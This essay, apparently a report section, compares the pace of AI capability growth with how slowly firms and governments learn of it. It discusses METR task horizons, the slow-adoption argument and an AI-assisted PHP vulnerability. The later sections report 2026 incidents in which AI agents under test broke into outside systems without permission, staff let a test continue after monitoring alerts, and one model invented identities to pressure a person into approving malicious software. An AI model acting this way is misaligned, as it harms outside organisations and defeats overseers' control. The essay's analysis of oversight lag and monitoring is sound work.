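At the recent pace, AI advances by a factor of 8 between a firm's yearly reviews, or about 1.7 between quarterly ones. Even in the slower case, it advances by more than a factor of 3 between yearly reviews. To keep the change between reviews within a factor of two, the firm has to review AI once per doubling time.

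Slow reviews add to the delay. In AvePoint's survey, concerns about security and governance had delayed generative AI by almost six months on average. If a firm tested the best available model at the start of such a delay and relied on the result at the end, the frontier would have moved by a factor of 2.8 by then.

An eightfold longer horizon doesn't make a model eight times as useful to the firm, or eight times as dangerous. The effect depends on how long the firm's tasks are. METR's curve, with the same steepness as in the earlier example, gives these success rates for a model whose 50% horizon grows from two hours to 16:

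| Length of task | Success with a 2-hour horizon | Success with a 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 96% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 84% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 63% |

A firm that uses AI for 15-minute jobs would see fewer mistakes but could carry on much as before. A firm that had ruled out AI for day-long jobs would have reason to reconsider, although a tool that fails more than a third of the time still needs close supervision.

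These figures also assume that the firm's work resembles METR's software tasks. OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks imply that the 80% horizon hardly changed between March and October 2026, even though the 50% horizon more than doubled. The formula describes frontier models, while the firm's own product may stay the same for months and then change overnight when the supplier replaces the model. The calendar alone is therefore a poor guide to when to retest. Briefly checking a public tracker every quarter and testing properly whenever a supplier changes a model would catch more than a thorough annual review.

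AI capabilities improve a lot between yearly reviews. It is unknown whether most firms' knowledge lags by that much, because the surveys of oversight contain little information on how often anyone at a firm checks what new models can do.

### The case that there is time to adapt

Some researchers think this kind of arithmetic exaggerates the problem. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. Methods can improve within months, but the later stages depend on how quickly people and organisations change their habits, rules and ways of working, which has historically taken decades.

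Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings, production lines and jobs around the new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, a model's test score may double while its effect on a hospital barely changes, which gives the hospital time to write rules and learn from small failures.

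Much of the evidence on the depth of adoption fits their argument, since most adopters use AI in only a few parts of the business and few executives report any effect on employment or productivity. If capability had translated directly into use, the last few years of progress should have had a clearer effect on businesses.

A more practical argument for following AI news less closely is that a firm needs to know about its own uses of AI, and most news about models has no bearing on them. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements gains nothing from reading about a record in mathematics. Staff time spent on this news also costs money, and a manager who has read many irrelevant announcements may well skip the next one, even if it is relevant.

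But the slow spread of AI protects a firm only if new capabilities can't reach it until it decides to adopt them. Copilot customers got new default models without deciding to. Such a switch changes existing uses immediately, because a different model answers the questions employees already ask. New uses will probably still spread slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly argue, because staff keep their old habits whatever the model can do.

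Slow adoption also helps only if people use the time to adapt, and some changes are hard to undo later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists society's dependence on AI among the developments that could make it politically difficult for governments to restrain the technology. If he is right, years of gradual adoption would narrow a government's choices even if nothing went wrong in the meantime. His argument is about catastrophic risk, however, so a reader who thinks such risk is remote can accept the slow-diffusion view for most of the economy.

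### When other people's AI causes the problem

The advice that a firm need only track its own uses of AI fails most clearly when other people's AI can harm it. In October 2026, organisations around the world took websites offline because of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that helps run about 70% of websites. A firm that had banned AI completely could still have had to spend that week updating its web server.

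Los Angeles Times' *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites* (2026) explains that people had noticed the underlying weakness by 2024, during PHP's first outside security audit in years. They saw no practical way for an attacker to use it, and each proposed repair had drawbacks, so work stalled. In 2026, AI helped show how an attack could work, though early press reports said it had discovered the flaws.

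When PHP runs out of memory, it immediately jumps to its clean-up routine, even if it was halfway through building a piece of data, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The routine then treats the half-built data as complete, and an attacker who controls what is in that part of memory can exploit this error to run commands on the server. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* quotes Sagi Tzadik of the security company Wiz as saying that the bug had gone unrepaired because an attacker couldn't use it, "at least, not a human one".

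The repair took about ten weeks from the time it became urgent:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | The security firm Calif begins an audit of PHP, with funding from OpenAI |
| 11 August | Repairing the flaws becomes the PHP team's top priority |
| 24 August | Wiz independently reports a way to attack |
| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record the first known attempts to use the flaws |
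| 20 October | Details leak online |
| 21 October | The PHP Foundation publishes the repair |
| 26 October | The US cybersecurity agency CISA confirms that attackers are using the flaws |

ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026) ("PHP developer urges use of patches to fix critical vulnerabilities in servers") gives the dates for the PHP team's work. The PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, called its delay since 2024 a "structural failure". It blamed its security team's decision-making and a lack of resources. Tom's Hardware puts the foundation's workforce at one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

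The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026) reports that government sites in Australia, Finland and the Netherlands went offline, and that insurers, transport operators and media companies carried out emergency maintenance. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution. PHP is used by 70% of websites, but far fewer than that shut down. Many companies' hosting providers installed the repair for them within hours.

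Other organisations did nothing for at least a week. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) cites a count by the security company Censys, which found 11.2 million PHP services with a repaired version and 32.5 million still vulnerable. Censys couldn't identify the version of another 60 million. The count is imprecise because some suppliers repair the software without changing the version number. Owners updated about 4.3 million services a day on 22 and 23 October, and then the pace fell sharply. Many of those not updated ran versions of PHP that had stopped receiving routine updates years before.

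So far the damage seems to be less than feared. By late October, attackers had used the flaws but not on a mass scale, according to the headline of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. This may be partly because of AI, which also helped test the repairs. But one round of updates was not enough, because another flaw reopened a similar line of attack a month later (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*).

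A manager who knew in the summer that AI models were rapidly getting better at cyberattacks had a reason to list the firm's web software, replace unsupported versions and practise updating at short notice, which are sensible precautions against human attackers too. Following AI progress wouldn't have revealed the flaws themselves, because the researchers kept them secret until the repair was nearly ready. The firm learned that it needed to act from an ordinary security bulletin. The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for general resilience over attempts to predict each danger, but it counts against relying on a long period of adjustment, because the PHP team had two years and didn't finish, and most website owners had a few days at best.

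### Capability and the capacity of public bodies

Budgets are a poor guide to whether public bodies are keeping up, because a test of a longer task doesn't necessarily need proportionally more staff. Besides the extra money for AISI, Britain will spend £100 million on a national laboratory that uses AI to detect and track biological threats, AFP reports, but these sums don't show whether an institute can do its job. A better measure is how long officials and the public take to learn of something important.

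The security incidents of 2026 make such a measurement possible. During tests or training, AI agents from four developers reached outside computer systems that they had no permission to enter:

| Developer | System entered | Date of entry | Public disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations | From April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Meta | One company | May | 5 August | 2 to 3 months |
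| Google | Three companies | May | 18 September | About 4 months |
| OpenAI | An Australian health statistics site | 18 June | 24 September | 14 weeks |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | 8 to 13 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 13 days from the start until OpenAI's statement |

Most of the disclosure dates are from the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face, the most serious of these incidents, became public fastest, mainly because Hugging Face noticed it. The company runs a large computing business and has people who look for intruders. It announced the attack four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

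An internal OpenAI team saw in late May that models in testing were using a flaw to reach the open internet, and a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The staff on call let the test continue. The tool had worked, so a second one would not have helped unless somebody was prepared to stop an expensive evaluation in response. Firms that run agents must also decide, on a smaller scale, whether to stop work after an alert.

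Anthropic's delay, by contrast, occurred because nobody had looked. It began its review after OpenAI's announcement and went through 141,006 test runs. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, had reached real organisations, in three separate incidents. The earliest dated from April (Willison, 2026). Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen logs would have had only a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Searching the logs for signs of internet access works much better, but someone has to think of doing it first.

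Google's delay was partly a delay in disclosure. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular, which runs security tests for developers, told those affected in late July. Google confirmed its incidents on 18 September, after journalists asked about them. Irregular also said that the breaches in its tests of models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all part of one issue. The attack on Hugging Face was separate. Irregular's test systems had live internet access, although the models had been told that they were in a simulation.

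Constantin concludes that one badly configured test shows a problem with managing a supplier, whereas four developers losing control of four models would show something about the models' capability. This distinction is a useful correction to a simple count of incidents. Still, an ordinary error in setting up a test can do more harm as models improve. The same mistake would have mattered much less with the models of 2023, which could rarely have broken into anything.

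The number of known incidents grew as people looked for them. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September that its agents might have affected their systems, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026). Outsiders found some attempts first. The research lab Transluce reported that agents had tried and apparently failed to hack a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June. It told the Canadian government on 28 September, about four months after the first attempt, and could not say with confidence whose agents they were.

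Testing by a public body carries the same danger. In August, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cyber tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and run it without its cyber safeguards. Anthropic later disclosed that the model had invented identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious software. The model was hard to turn away from the attack, even after someone told it that real people were involved. An institute must therefore be able to contain models as well as measure them, and its containment has to improve as models do.

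These delays are long compared with the pace of progress. At one doubling every four months, the frontier advanced by a factor of about 1.7 in the 14 weeks before Australians heard about the health statistics site, and it roughly doubled before Google's disclosure. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the incident. The delay did little direct harm because the site held no personal data, but other governments could have checked their own logs in July if they had known.

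This comparison gives the clearest evidence of the three that monitoring lags. Victims, developers, a test supplier, journalists and outside researchers revealed the incidents in the table, and governments mostly learned of the incidents from them. But fast progress explains only part of the lag. Anthropic could have searched its logs in May, and Google could have spoken in early August. Disclosure rules could shorten such delays even if the science of testing did not improve.

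### The predictions of 2021

Whittlestone and Clark's three predictions were conditional on governments not adopting their proposal. Governments have since adopted part of it. Britain has a permanent testing institute, the EU has an office that can demand documents, and the United States has a centre that no longer publishes its reports. Customers still have no regular official test results for the AI products they use. Partial adoption makes the predictions hard to refute, because any that failed could be attributed to the part governments adopted.

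**Companies will deploy AI at other people's expense, and governments will lack the tools to respond.** The record supports this prediction only in part. The agent incidents did force outsiders to investigate intrusions and clean up their systems. But they happened in tests and training rather than in products on sale. The prediction was that companies would take advantage of weak monitoring, whereas the known causes were errors and poor judgement. Governments also have more tools than in 2021. The EU has been able to investigate and fine developers since August 2026, although it has yet to show that its powers cover models under test.

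**The gap in information will widen, deployments will surprise officials, and hasty laws will follow.** Examples of surprise are easy to find. Albanese learned of an intrusion into a government site after three months, and AISI's directors had to rely on developers' own figures for their warning about automated research. It is less clear whether the gap has widened since 2021. Companies now use models internally that are stronger than anything officials can buy, but AISI and METR also see things inside those companies that no outsider saw five years ago.

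Whittlestone and Clark's prediction that poorly informed governments would rush into laws has mostly turned out wrong so far. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk uses, Congress has passed no federal reporting law, and Britain has preferred voluntary standards. The nearest thing to a rushed response is the single page that six companies signed at the White House, and that isn't a law. Uncertainty can just as easily lead a government to put off a decision.

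**Others will fill the gap, most likely with measurement that serves narrow commercial interests.** This is the most accurate of the three predictions, at least for businesses' own oversight of AI. Most surveys of that oversight come from companies that sell ways to improve it. Developers also choose and pay some of the people who test their models. Irregular, whose misconfigured tests let several developers' models onto the internet, is a private company that works for the developers. The prediction is less accurate for measurement of AI capabilities. METR takes no payment from developers for its risk assessments, AISI is a public body, and Epoch AI publishes results that developers don't always like. Whittlestone and Clark didn't foresee how much of the measurement would be done by nonprofits that depend on donations and on access that a developer can withdraw.
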